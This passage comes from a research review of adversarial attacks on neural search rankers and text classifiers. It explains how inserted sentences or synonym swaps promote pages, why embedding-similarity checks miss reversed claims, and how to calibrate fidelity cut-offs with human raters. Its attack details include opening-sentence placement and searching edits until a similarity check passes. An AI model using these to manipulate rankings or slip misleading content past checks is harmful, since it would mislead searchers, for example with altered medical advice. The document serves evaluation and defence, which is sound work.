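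Among the bottom-ranked passages, the new sentence was not about the right subject in 67 of 100 cases. In one example, the query asked how long a day lasts on Venus, and the target passage gave processing times for disability hearings. CRAFT added a sentence about the planet's rotation, which made the passage less coherent and still did not raise its rank far enough.

### Where the new sentence goes

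Most successful insertions come at the very start of the page. Bigdeli and colleagues tried CRAFT's training sentences at different positions in 5,000 mid-ranked passages and recorded the best result for each passage:

| Position of the new sentence | Passages | Reached the top ten | Rank gain | BERTScore F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3,134 | 72.9% | 63.2 | 0.87 |
| After the first sentence | 961 | 54.4% | 57.7 | 0.88 |
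| After the second | 371 | 44.5% | 51.6 | 0.89 |
| After the third | 163 | 33.1% | 50.6 | 0.89 |
| After the fourth or later | 371 | 22.4% | 40.5 | 0.88 |

The gain is larger at the start and BERTScore hardly changes from row to row, but the rows contain different passages. Each passage appears only in the row for the position that worked best, so a passage is in the last row only if no earlier position did better. Passages in the last row may be harder to promote, and they must have at least four sentences. The gap between 72.9% and 22.4% therefore does not show how much a given page would lose if the same sentence moved from the start to the end.

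In a cleaner test, Wang and colleagues added five tokens to web documents, either at the start, in the middle, at the end, at random places or beside the words that most influenced the score. Adding them at the start changed the ranking far more than adding them anywhere else. The researchers suspect that BERT rankers give opening words more weight when scoring relevance, but they didn't test this.

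An attacker needs a good surrogate to exploit the effect. With the best surrogate, IDEM put its sentence at the start of 83.9% of mid-ranked passages. With the surrogate trained on other data, it did so for only 22.3%, and the average gain fell from 67.0 to 58.1 positions.

A new sentence may also harm the message most at the start of the page. A sentence's position has little effect on BERTScore, but a visitor may interpret the rest of the page in light of the first sentence.

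### New claims beside the old text

A new sentence can change a page's message even if the original text is left intact. *EMPRA* includes a 43-word passage that advises readers to tell their health care provider about any supplements and explains that some nutritional needs rise during pregnancy. The passage does not say whether anyone can take prenatal vitamins, which is the query.

IDEM added an eight-word opening sentence saying that children cannot take them, and the passage rose from position 91 to 2. EMPRA's opening sentence said that anyone can take them during pregnancy, and the passage reached position 1. Both versions keep every word of the original, but they would give readers different medical advice.

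The baby-sling page has a similar problem. The original recommends a sling or a front carrier. One version of IDEM added that carrying a baby on the back is always a good idea. The addition helped the page reach position 9, but it gives broad safety advice that the original did not.

Other additions are harmless. For a query about filling in an income tax return, CRAFT-Llama began a page on tax forms with a bland remark about checking each section for accuracy. The page rose from position 72 to 4, and its advice stayed the same. AttChain raised the same page to position 17 by adding advice on filing a return for a child, although the original was about people employed by a religious congregation. AttChain's addition changed the subject, which a count of added tokens would not show.

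CRAFT's "coherence" test measures how well a training sentence fits the query, not how well it fits the target page. To pass, a sentence must contain at least five key terms, or close equivalents, taken from the query and the top-ranked pages. None of these terms come from the target page, so a sentence could pass while contradicting the text around it. Bigdeli and colleagues acknowledge that they assessed fidelity only after generating the attacks, and suggest that future training data should exclude any sentence that lowers similarity too much.

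## When does a high similarity score hide a changed meaning?

Most similarity scores largely reflect how much wording two texts share. Changing one word can reverse a claim, so an edited page can score above 0.9 and still have a different meaning. This problem occurs with both word substitutions and added sentences.

### How high is 0.95?

Wu and colleagues compared PRADA with some deliberately crude edits, including putting random words at the start of a page, as described earlier. Another edit replaced the last 50 words of a document, or the last 20 of a passage, with their nearest neighbours in GloVe, a set of word embeddings learned from which words occur together.

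| Edit | Words changed, documents | USE similarity, documents | Words changed, passages | USE similarity, passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words at the start | 13.0% | 0.909 | 24.5% | 0.781 |
| GloVe neighbours at the end | 13.0% | 0.947 | 24.5% | 0.862 |
| PRADA | 4.0% | 0.952 | 7.8% | 0.932 |

A document that opens with random words still has a USE similarity of about 0.91. PRADA's 0.952 is slightly less than halfway from there to a perfect score. Random words lower the score more on passages, where they make up more of the text.

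The similarity score is also a poor guide to the kind of edit made. Document scores were almost the same when replacement words came from fifty GloVe neighbours, which can include opposites, as when they came from PRADA's much smaller set of near-synonyms.

Despite a similarity score of 0.952, PRADA's edits did not fully satisfy human readers. Three annotators compared 360 of the edited documents with the originals and gave them an average consistency grade of 1.37 out of 2. At least 31% of the grades must therefore have been below 2, "completely consistent", and the share could be as high as 63% if all of those grades were 1.

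The human score of 1.37 out of 2 can't be rescaled and compared with the cosine similarity of 0.952, because the human grades are three verbal descriptions and the step from 1 to 2 doesn't correspond to any particular change in cosine. Wu and colleagues also gave the annotators no harmless paraphrases to grade, so some of the shortfall may reflect strict grading.

### Synonyms in the wrong sense

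Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined the word swaps these attacks make. They studied attacks on text classifiers, but ranking attacks choose and check words in much the same way.

One of these attacks, PWWS, takes its replacements from WordNet, a database that groups English words by sense. In 4,140 successful attacks on a classifier of news topics, PWWS swapped 26,600 words. Only 20.2% of the replacements were synonyms in the right sense. Another 75.4% were synonyms of the original word in some other sense, and most of the rest were different forms of the same word. In a report about a scientist who analysed a poisoned politician's blood, for example, *blood* became *lineage*. (An appendix table for the same 26,600 swaps puts the right-sense share even lower, at 16.2%.)

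TextFooler is a closer comparison to PRADA than PWWS, which has no similarity check. Like PRADA, TextFooler uses counter-fitted word embeddings and a minimum word similarity of 0.5. When it attacked the same classifier, Chiang and Lee found that 0.8% of its swaps were right-sense synonyms and 3.3% were wrong-sense synonyms. For 90.9%, they found no relation to the original word in WordNet. This test is strict because WordNet doesn't list every acceptable replacement, and nobody rated the unlisted ones. One of TextFooler's swaps, *debate* for *talks*, is tolerable, but another replaced *Singapore* with *Malaysia* in a text about a group of arthritis patients.

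### Why the checks let them through

Chiang and Lee then tested whether sentence similarity could filter out bad swaps. They took news items that TextFooler had attacked and replaced up to ten of the words it had changed, using one kind of replacement at a time. They measured USE similarity in a window of seven words on either side of the latest change.

Replacing words with antonyms lowered similarity by about as much as replacing them with synonyms, whether or not the synonyms had the right sense. Even when the replacements were random common words, similarity stayed above roughly 0.80, while many attacks set their threshold at about 0.85 or lower. Comparing whole sentences gave even higher scores. Two stronger encoders showed a similar pattern. Two others, trained further on human similarity ratings, separated antonyms from synonyms better on average.

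In *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022) attribute high similarity scores for changed meanings to the way encoders are trained. Encoders learn largely by predicting words or sentences from context, and opposites occur in similar contexts. For example, "This movie is so good" has a USE similarity of 0.90 to "This movie is so bad" and 0.89 to "This movie is so tasty".

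Word-level similarity was a better filter for antonyms. Chiang and Lee compared right-sense synonyms with one kind of bad swap at a time, accepting every word whose cosine similarity to the original was above a cut-off. Precision is the share of accepted swaps that are right-sense synonyms, and recall is the share of right-sense synonyms that the filter accepts. Lowering the cut-off raises recall but usually lowers precision, because more bad swaps are accepted. The area under the precision-recall curve summarises the results across all cut-offs.

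Suppose four candidate swaps, ranked from highest cosine similarity to lowest, are good, bad, good and bad. Accepting only the first gives a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5. Accepting the first three gives a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 1. The average of the two precisions, 0.83, is a standard estimate of the area under the precision-recall curve. A perfect filter scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5 if good and bad swaps are equally common.

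| Bad swap to separate from right-sense synonyms | Area under the precision-recall curve |
|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.980 |
| Random rare words | 0.919 |
| Random common words | 0.900 |
| Wrong-sense synonyms | 0.627 |
| Other forms of the same word | 0.433 |

Counter-fitting is designed to produce the result for antonyms. It can't separate a word's senses, because each word has a single embedding whatever the context. *Urge* is as close to *recommend* in a film review as in travel advice. PRADA's word filter should therefore keep out most opposites but let through many words that fit only in other sentences.

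### Fooling the similarity model

When an attack uses one model to check edits meant to fool another, either model can be wrong. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) uses the term "second-order adversarial examples" for edits that change the meaning but still pass the similarity check. In one example, the target model had to decide whether a sentence followed from a description of two seated men. The attack changed "Two men are sitting down" to "Two women are standing down", and the model correctly changed its answer from yes to no. The edit would still count as a successful attack because its USE similarity was 0.93.

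A study can also wrongly attribute an error to the ranker. If an edit changes what a page says so that it answers the query, and the similarity score stays high, the study records a ranker error, even though the actual error may be the similarity model's failure to detect the change in meaning.

Morris searched for edits that reverse a text's meaning but still score as similar. The search replaced at least three words with antonyms, used a language model to reject implausible wording, and kept only texts above a similarity threshold. In a comparison with ordinary attacks on nine classifiers, USE was better than BERTScore at admitting valid edits while keeping out these reversals, although the difference was negligible on one classifier (0.383 against 0.382 on a scale from 0 to 1). BERTScore did better on a separate set of tricky paraphrases, and Morris suggests it may be the better measure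 when only one or two words change.

Valid adversarial examples were more than twice as common as second-order ones. This is somewhat reassuring, but the search needed three replaceable words with listed antonyms, and many words have none. It also didn't cover changed numbers, wrong senses or contradictory additions.

A similarity score also becomes less trustworthy when an attacker searches for edits that score well. Suppose a similarity check wrongly passes 1% of edits that change the meaning. If the errors are independent, an attacker who tries 500 such edits has a 99% chance that at least one will pass. And if pages with a changed meaning rank higher than faithful ones, an attacker who keeps the highest-ranked page that passes will tend to keep one whose changed meaning the check missed.

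A high similarity score is more likely to hide a changed meaning when the attack used that score to choose its edits. PRADA is less exposed to this problem because its published procedure chooses words without calculating USE similarity. RL-MARA is more exposed because it rewards edits partly for a similarity rating from ChatGPT. A study can reduce the problem by reporting a second measure that the attack didn't use, but the two measures need different weaknesses. For example, USE similarity is a poor check on another encoder if both give high scores to antonyms.

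### Four small edits

The invented examples below show that changing a few words can seriously change a text's meaning. They include ROUGE-L recall, the share of the original words that remain in their original order, for comparison.

| Change | Original | Edited | ROUGE-L recall | What should catch it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The glaze is safe for cats. | The glaze is not safe for cats. | 1.00 | Entailment check |
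| Changed number | Water the cactus every 14 days. | Water the cactus every 4 days. | 0.83 | Direct comparison of numbers; entailment check |
| Reversed recommendation | We recommend clay pots over plastic ones. | We recommend plastic pots over clay ones. | 0.71 | Entailment check; human reader |
| Contradictory addition | Delivery is free. | Delivery is free. Delivery costs £6. | 1.00 | Entailment check on each added sentence |

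Edit distance detects all four changes, but it would give the same values for harmless edits of the same size. The reversed recommendation is especially hard to detect with the averaging version of USE, which loses most of the word order.

OrigFaith counts the contradictory addition the same as a harmless remark. An entailment model that distinguishes "contradicts" from "does not follow" could report contradictions separately, and a single contradiction would be enough to flag the page.

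### Do newer embedding models do better?

Recent tests show the same failures in newer embedding models, though some models do better than others. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) compared a headline about a polar bear study and obesity with a paraphrase, which people had rated 0.96 for similarity, and with a simple negation. Most of the general-purpose models it tested failed to rate the paraphrase as clearly closer to the headline than the negation was. *Sentence Smith* (2025) reported more favourable results. Many models were moderately robust to reversed claims, although negations and antonyms confused models more than replacing a word with a more general one did.

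In *Coverage Under Contradiction*, Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whole documents. They used a language model to rewrite only the part of each document that supported a claim, so that it supported the opposite, producing about 63,000 pairs of original and edited documents. Where the edit changed less than 2% of the characters, the embedding model Qwen3 scored the original higher for the query in 58% of pairs, and another model, Jina, did so in 56%. Guessing would give 50%. BM25 scored the original higher in 84%.

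BM25 only counts words, so its result can't reflect the meaning of the negation. The rewriting probably removed some query words or made the document longer. The embedding models' scores typically differ by about 0.01 or less, which shows that reversing a claim barely affects how these models match a document to a query. Those scores aren't clearly wrong, because a document that contradicts the usual answer is still about the query's subject.

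Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, studied a case closer to the fidelity constraint: software that accepts a rewritten instruction if its cosine similarity to the original is high enough. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" in a safety instruction left a similarity of 0.9608, well above the required 0.60. The software accepted all 56 edits that broke the meaning and all 15 faithful rewrites.

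A stricter threshold would not have helped much, because the harmful edits scored between 0.832 and 0.9997 and the faithful rewrites between 0.869 and 0.993. Among the harmful edits, changes of quantity and changes from *must* to *should* scored highest relative to the faithful rewrites. Negation was slightly easier to detect, though still no better than chance.

Frias attributes the overlap to wording. People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but restate it faithfully by replacing most of the words. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared equal amounts of wording with the original, the two best encoders gave the paraphrase a higher similarity score than the reversal 79% to 90% of the time. So some embeddings do capture whether the meaning changed, but a single similarity threshold mixes this up with how much the wording changed. The samples were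 small, with ten pairs for each combination of meaning and wording, and one annotator labelled them.

A faithful rewrite of a whole page can get a lower similarity score than a one-word edit that reverses the page's meaning. Ranking attacks by similarity may therefore penalise rewriting for its new wording, even when no meaning is lost.

Embedding models also remain weak on numbers. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 of them on questions such as who owns over 15% of a company, each with two answers that differed only in the number. On average, the models placed the right answer closer to the question 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models built on large language models averaged 56%, and the best single result was 74%, on decimals such as 0.8. This task is harder than noticing that a number has changed, because it requires comparing two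 quantities. A program that lists the numbers in each text would detect *14* becoming *4* without any embedding.

### Stricter filters and retrained encoders

The simplest remedy is to require closer synonyms. A revised version of TextFooler raises the minimum word similarity from 0.5 to 0.9, tightens the sentence threshold and adds a grammar checker. Chiang and Lee found that its swaps were often different forms of the same word, such as *marketed* for *market*. This follows from the score of 0.433 in the table above, because a higher cut-off removes true synonyms before it removes word forms. The grammar checker doesn't make up for this. When Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 wrong verb forms into each of 1,039 correct texts, the checker reported an average of 0.97 errors per text.

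The stricter attack also rarely works. When Herel and colleagues tested it with USE on four datasets, it succeeded in at most 2.6% of attempts, compared with 69% to 96% for TextFooler with USE.

Herel and colleagues prefer to replace the encoder with one that averages the embeddings from seven classifiers trained on labelled data, including sentiment labels that force *good* and *bad* apart. This encoder gives the two film sentences a similarity of 0.63 instead of 0.90. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) instead trains existing encoders further on examples of negation and hedging written by a language model. Such training can be expected to help only with the distinctions it includes, so an encoder that has learned to separate praise from criticism may still treat 14 days and 4 days as equivalent.

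Frias's results are a reason to test any repair on text from another source. Frias built a filter that combined cosine similarity with the amount of shared wording, then tested it on two other sets of examples. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on harmful edits and on faithful ones) was 75% on the first set and 53% on the second, which was written in a separate session without access to the other examples.

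### Entailment models and language-model judges

Entailment models measure the right thing, which is whether one text supports the other, but the one Frias tried also did much worse on new material. Given a faithful and a harmful edit, it scored the faithful one higher 83% of the time on the first set and 53% on the second. The second set had only 40 examples, with an uncertainty range of 36% to 71%, so the result is a reason to test entailment models on the pages in question rather than abandon them.

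Large language models detect more changes in meaning, but how much a change affects their score depends on the model and the document's length. In *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026) had seven models rate the similarity of two Wikipedia extracts that differed in one sentence, on a scale from 0 to 100. They negated the sentence, changed a name in it, or swapped *and* with *or*. Every model lowered its score most for negation and least for the swapped conjunction.

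All seven models also gave higher scores to longer documents. When the middle sentence of a 19-sentence document was negated, GPT-5.6 Sol's scores were consistently close to perfect, while the older GPT-4o's scores varied widely. GPT-4o and Gemma 4 also penalised an early change more than a late one, by up to about six points on average. In nearly all settings, the models penalised a change less when the surrounding text was about something else. The same effect may benefit an attacker who adds an unrelated sentence to a page.

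A long document with one sentence's meaning reversed can deserve a near-perfect similarity rating, because it is nearly the same as the original. Overall similarity is therefore the wrong measure when one false sentence matters. Narrower questions may work better. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna marked answers to negated questions as pass, fail or uncertain on specific criteria, and its verdicts closely matched human ones. However, it was judging answers to single questions, not whole pages.

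Even judging whether two opposing claims could both be true can be hard. Abrishamchian and colleagues put this question to two language models for a set of claim pairs. The models gave the same answer for 53% of the pairs, hardly more than expected by chance.

### Checking with people

Human checks can greatly reduce an attack's measured success rate. Herel and colleagues showed five annotators 100 of TextFooler's successful edits from each of four datasets and counted an edit as faithful if its average rating was in the upper half of the scale. When only faithful edits counted as successes, the success rate fell from 96.4% to 41.5% for film reviews and from 90.5% to 7.2% for the longer Yelp reviews, where only about 8 of the 100 edits had kept their meaning. When the researchers used their own encoder as the filter, about 42 of 100 Yelp edits passed the human check, which was a large improvement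 but still less than half.

Human annotators also disagree about whether an edit changed the meaning. Two annotators checked 120 of the document pairs from Abrishamchian and colleagues, all of which a language model had already approved. One judged that the edited document no longer supported the original claim in 88% of cases, and the other in only 58%. Checking therefore requires several annotators and a precise question, which makes it expensive to check more than a sample.

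PRADA raised 96.7% of its targets on long documents. If the grades were unrelated to whether a page rose, a similar adjustment that counts only faithful edits, those graded "completely consistent", would reduce this success rate to roughly 36% to 66%.

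## How similar must the edited page be for the attack to count?

Ranking research has no agreed similarity threshold. The main studies count an attack as a success if the page rises at all, and they report the average similarity of the edited pages separately. Researchers who attack text classifiers have used human ratings to set a threshold, and applying it cut success rates from 85% or more to below 15%.

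### What ranking studies enforce

Wu and colleagues require Sim(d, d′) ≥ ε but give no value for ε. In their set-up, they specify only the cap on altered tokens and a minimum cosine similarity of 0.5 between a word and its replacement. This minimum applies to each word pair separately, so it doesn't limit how much 50 replacements together can change a document. Their success rate counts any rise in rank, regardless of similarity.

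Later studies follow the same pattern:

| Attack | Limits during the attack | What counts as success | Similarity reported afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 50 words per document or 20 per passage; word similarity of at least 0.5 | Any rise | Average USE similarity |
| One-word attack | One word | Any rise | Average USE similarity |
| CRAFT | Original text stays unchanged | Any rise | Average BERTScore F1 |

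Bigdeli and colleagues say that the text CRAFT adds must not cause semantic drift, but they set no numerical limit on drift. They argue that adding text without altering the original limits the change by design. However, adding about 20 tokens to a short passage is a large change.

*RobustMask*, which proposes a defence, lets the attacker change at most R words, where R can be as large as the number of words in the document. It treats preserving the meaning for human readers as ideal but does not require it.

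### One success rate, two averages

A success rate and an average similarity don't show how many edits did well on both. Suppose an attacker edits ten pages, with these invented results:

| Page | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to original | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Rose in rank | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

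A paper in the usual style would report 80% success and an average similarity of 0.95. But with a cut-off of 0.97, only the first three pages both rise and pass, so success is 30%. This stricter figure, which can be called gated success, is

gated success = (1/n) Σ 1[page i rises and Sim(dᵢ, dᵢ′) ≥ ε],

where n is the number of pages attacked and the bracket counts 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. For the same ten edits, it is 80% at a cut-off of 0.90, 50% at 0.95 and 10% at 0.99.

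The published success rate and average similarity don't determine gated success. If all ten edits had scored 0.95, none would have passed a cut-off of 0.97. If the eight successful edits had scored 0.97 and the other two 0.87, the average would still be 0.95, but gated success would be 80%. Similarly, PRADA's success rate of 96.7% and average USE similarity of 0.952 on long documents are compatible with a gated success rate anywhere from about 1% to 96.7% at a cut-off of 0.95.

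Applying a cut-off only to finished edits can also make an attack look weaker than it is. PRADA keeps every swap that improves the rank, so a page that fails the cut-off after 15 swaps might have passed it after five and still have risen in rank. A fairer test builds the cut-off into the attack, so the attack can search for an edit that meets it.

### Setting a cut-off with human ratings

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, by Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), is the most useful guide to how much similarity to require. They studied TextFooler, the attack on text classifiers described earlier, and GeneticAttack, which also replaces words with synonyms.

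Morris and colleagues showed judges the original and edited texts side by side, with the differences highlighted, and asked whether they agreed that "the changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning". Earlier studies had often asked how similar two texts were, but they argued that people may call two sentences similar because they share most of their words, even if the meanings differ. Judges answered on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and Morris and colleagues counted an edit as preserving the meaning if its average rating was at least 4 ("agree").

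Ten judges rated each of 100 successful edits for every combination of attack and dataset. TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28, close to "not sure", and GeneticAttack's averaged 2.70. TextFooler scored higher even though its minimum similarity for individual words was lower, at 0.5 compared with GeneticAttack's 0.75. The researchers suspect this is because TextFooler also uses the Universal Sentence Encoder to compare whole texts.

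They then looked for stricter limits that would bring the average up to 4:

1. For single words, they showed people pairs of words and asked whether replacing one with the other would generally preserve a sentence's meaning. They grouped the answers by the words' cosine similarity and chose a minimum of 0.90.
2. For whole texts, they kept the word minimum at 0.90 and generated edits with sentence-similarity minimums of 0.95, 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99. Ten people rated each of 100 edits per level. At 0.98, the judges agreed on average that the edits preserved the meaning.

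With both limits and a grammar checker in place, the average rating rose from 3.41 to 4.06 for IMDB film reviews and from 3.37 to 4.18 for single-sentence film reviews. The calibrated attack missed the required rating only for Yelp business reviews, where the average rose from 3.05 to 3.94. TextFooler's success rate fell from 85.0% to 13.9% on IMDB and from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp.

Some edits may have scored well below 4 even though the average rating was 4.06. An average similarity has the same weakness. The judges also disagreed a good deal. On a typical edit from the stricter attack, between five and six of the ten judges chose the most common of the five answers.

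### Which limit matters most

Morris and colleagues also ran the stricter attack with one limit removed at a time. The table compares the success rates of these versions with that of the original TextFooler. SNLI and MNLI are collections of sentence pairs, and the classifier decides whether one sentence in each pair follows from the other.

| Texts | Original TextFooler | All three limits | No grammar checker | No sentence minimum | No word minimum |
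|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 15.0% | 45.0% | 87.1% |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 5.8% | 22.9% | 74.6% |
| Single-sentence film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% | 11.6% | 28.7% | 52.9% |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | 9.0% | 31.2% | 69.8% |
| MNLI | 95.1% | 14.3% | 15.4% | 44.4% | 82.7% |

(The main results give 14.8% for the stricter attack on MNLI.)

The minimum word similarity restricts the attack far more than the minimum sentence similarity does, and the grammar checker makes little difference. The calibrated value that applies most directly to PRADA is the word minimum of 0.90, because PRADA filters synonyms in the same way as TextFooler. Raising PRADA's minimum to 0.90 would probably rule out many of its swaps, but it would still allow swaps between different forms of the same word.

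### Why 0.98 applies only to the original test

The sentence minimum of 0.98 is harder to transfer because it is specific to one encoder, a BERT model trained further to rate sentence similarity. Another encoder can give the same edit a very different score. Herel and colleagues ran the stricter TextFooler on film reviews with three similarity measures. The attack succeeded in 0.3% of attempts with USE, 5.7% with BERTScore and 12.6% with their own encoder, for which they chose a minimum of 0.95.

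Results from ranking research suggest that a minimum USE similarity of 0.98 would be too strict for passages. In tests by Karmakar and colleagues, the best one-word attack had an average similarity of 0.96 or 0.97. The minimum would therefore reject a typical one-word insertion, although one added word seldom changes what a passage says. It would probably reject most of PRADA's edits too.

A sentence minimum of 0.98 can be too lenient for long texts. The last column of the table shows how often the attack succeeded when this minimum was the main constraint. On single-sentence film reviews, which average about 20 words, success was 52.9%, compared with 86.6% for the original TextFooler. On the much longer IMDB reviews it was 87.1%, compared with 85.0% for the original, so the minimum barely hindered the attack. This is probably because replacing one word changes the embedding of a long text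 very little. Length doesn't fully explain the difference, since the minimum did restrict the attack on Yelp reviews, which are also long. Still, a web document of more than a thousand words would probably need a higher minimum than a 58-word passage.

How well a minimum of 0.98 works also depends on the kind of edit. Every edit that people rated at 0.98 was a set of synonym swaps that had already passed the word minimum of 0.90. That word minimum doesn't apply to an added sentence, which replaces no words, and on a long page the sentence could contradict the original and still score above 0.98. A minimum of 0.98 could also reject many rewrites that kept the meaning, since Frias's faithful rewrites scored as low as 0.87.

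### Counting only edits that people accept

A study can avoid choosing a similarity cut-off by asking people about a sample of the successful edits, as Herel and colleagues did in the tests described earlier. They call the result the "real attack success rate":

real success = success rate × share of successful edits that people accept.

On offensive tweets, TextFooler with USE fooled the classifier in 75.4% of attempts. People accepted about 27 of the 100 edits they checked, so the success rate falls to 20.4% if only accepted edits count. For hate speech tweets, it falls from 69.1% to 27.0%.

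These figures come from small samples. With 27 acceptances in 100, the usual margin of error puts the real success rate for offensive tweets between about 14% and 27%. The standard was also more lenient than the calibration study's. An average rating halfway between "disagree" and "agree" was enough, and the question was whether the texts had a "similar meaning", which is close to the wording Morris and colleagues had warned against.

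Even so, human checking reveals a cost of strict cut-offs that automatic scores can't. On film reviews, using their own encoder, Herel and colleagues compared the original TextFooler with the stricter version:

| Version | Success rate | Share of edits that people accepted | Real success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original TextFooler | 89.0% | 69% | 61.4% |
| Stricter TextFooler | 12.6% | 94% | 11.8% |

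People accepted nearly all of the stricter version's edits, but the original produced about five times as many acceptable ones. The strict limits excluded many faithful edits along with the bad ones. The 12.6% success rate under these limits therefore understates how often the classifier fails on edited text that keeps its meaning. Similarly, a ranking study that used only a strict cut-off could make a ranker look safer than it is.

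For ranking attacks, the human check should apply to the size of the rank gain as well as the success rate. If people reject the edits that raise pages the most, the average gain among accepted edits will be lower than the average among all edits, and the success rate alone would not show this.

### Comparing the effect with the size of the edit

Michel and colleagues use no fixed cut-off in their work on machine translation. They ask whether an edit damages the translation more than it changes the source sentence. If s is the similarity between the original and edited source, from 0 to 1, and D is the relative fall in the translation's score against a human reference,

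D = max(0, (old score − new score) / old score),

then the attack succeeds if

s + D > 1.

An attack succeeds when s + D > 1, where s is the similarity between the original and edited source and D is the proportional drop in the translation's score. This is the same as D > 1 − s, where 1 − s is the amount of change to the source. In one example, misspellings in a French sentence left a source similarity of 0.81 and lowered the translation's score by 84%. The sum is 1.65, so the attack succeeds. In another, the source similarity was 0.54 and the translation's score did not fall, so the attack fails.

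The criterion can reverse the order of attacks. The table gives the averages for one French-to-English model when each attack changed up to three words:

| Permitted changes | Source similarity | Damage to translation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any replacement word | 0.743 | 0.256 | 0.999 |
| Words with nearby embeddings | 0.776 | 0.152 | 0.928 |
| Swapped letters within words | 0.866 | 0.236 | 1.102 |

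Unrestricted replacement did the most damage, but swapping letters did nearly as much and left the source more recognisable. Only letter swaps exceeded 1 on average.

To use this for ranking, a researcher would have to express rank gain on a scale from 0 to 1. One simple choice is the share of the available positions that a page gains,

G = (old position − new position) / (old position − 1).

The light edit of the cactus page raises it from position 60 to 15, so G = 45/59, or 0.76. Adding the invented similarity of 0.90 gives a sum of 1.66. A page that climbs only from 60 to 59 has G = 0.017 and would need a similarity above 0.983 for the sum to exceed 1. Trivial rises therefore count for little under this criterion, unlike under the usual success rate.

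However, the full cactus rewrite also passes. Its similarity is only 0.40, but it has the same G of 0.76, for a sum of 1.16, even though it no longer mentions the pots. The threshold of 1 also makes sense only if similarity and G have comparable scales. If the similarity measure gives unrelated texts a score of 0.83, as BERTScore can, a page on a different subject would pass by gaining 18% of the available positions. Michel and colleagues recommend reporting the two numbers separately and adding them only when a single number is necessary, which seems even more sensible for ranking.

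They also roughly calibrated chrF, their measure of shared character strings, against human ratings. Of the French pairs that people rated 4 or 5 out of 5 for preserved meaning, 90% had a chrF above 78 out of 100. A cut-off of 78 would therefore keep about 90% of faithful edits of this kind, but this figure doesn't measure how many unfaithful edits would also pass.

### A language model as the judge

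A language model can judge similarity in place of a formula. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) studied attacks on language models used as classifiers, such as spam filters. A judge model rated each edited text's similarity to the original from 1 to 10. The attack had up to eight rounds of feedback to find an edit that fooled the classifier and met a minimum rating.

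The minimum depended on the judge. Llama-3-70B gave dissimilar pairs a 1 or 2 and similar pairs at least a 6, with nothing in between, so Sultana and colleagues set its minimum at 6. For GPT-4o they chose 7, because the better edits appeared at that level. They reported success at minimums of 5 and 7 for both:

| Texts | GPT-4o, minimum 5 | GPT-4o, minimum 7 | Llama-3-70B, minimum 5 | Llama-3-70B, minimum 7 |
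|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 48.5% | 51.5% | 62.9% | 40.6% |
| Hate speech | 94.6% | 96.8% | 98.9% | 96.6% |
| Toxic comments | 73.0% | 69.0% | 88.0% | 80.0% |
| False political claims | 70.9% | 59.5% | 100% | 100% |

A stricter similarity minimum should not raise success, and the researchers attribute the two small increases to variation in the models' output. The choice of minimum can matter a great deal, as the 22-point fall for spam shows, although the researchers describe the attack as consistent across minimums. Reporting both figures lets readers see the difference.

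A language-model judge can recognize opposite meanings that embeddings miss. GPT-4o gave 1 out of 10 to a pair of sentences, one calling a project a complete success and the other a complete failure, whereas their BERTScore F1 was 0.96. But both judges made mistakes on real edits. Llama-3-70B rated spam messages highly even when they kept only fragments of the original. Some false political claims passed after the attack placed them in fictional scenarios. The judge and the attacker were the same model with different instructions, so they may have shared blind spots.

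The definition of "similar" was also flexible. In one accepted case, a message asking people to phone about a customer service announcement became a message about changes to their bill, with the same phone number. The two messages had a USE similarity of 0.29. Sultana and colleagues defend such edits because they still serve the sender's purpose, and suggest adjusting the judge's instructions to suit the attacker's aims. That may be reasonable for a spammer who only wants a phone call, but an edit that changed the content this much would be a failure for a shop that wants to keep its product description.

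GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B are now old models, and newer ones are likely to make fewer mistakes. Researchers would still have to set the minimum separately for each judge, since these two used the same ten-point scale so differently.

### Choosing and reporting a cut-off

The evidence from these studies suggests a procedure that a ranking study could follow:

1. Decide what has to survive, given the purpose of the study. For an advertiser it may be one offer, while a claim that the ranker made an error requires the page's information to stay essentially the same.
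2. Collect edits from the attack being tested, on pages of the same length and type as those in the main experiment. Add harmless paraphrases and small reversals, such as changed numbers, so that raters see clear cases of both kinds.
3. Ask several people whether the changes preserve what has to survive, and fix the rule for accepting an edit in advance. Morris and colleagues recommend mixing in some easy pairs with known answers, so that researchers can discard the ratings of careless judges.
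4. Choose the cut-off from these ratings. One reasonable rule is to take the lowest value at which people accept at least 90% of the edits that pass. If no value achieves this, the similarity score is unsuitable as a gate and the study should rely on human checks.
5. Test the cut-off on pages and queries that played no part in choosing it. Report how many passing edits people reject, and how many faithful edits the cut-off excludes.
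6. Run the attack again with the cut-off built in, and report success and average rank gain at several values on either side of it.

Step 4 uses the share of acceptable edits because an average rating of 4 can hide many unacceptable ones. Step 5 guards against choosing a cut-off that fits the calibration sample only by chance. With 100 passing edits, an observed acceptance rate of 90% has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so small differences in acceptance rate between cut-offs could be due to chance.

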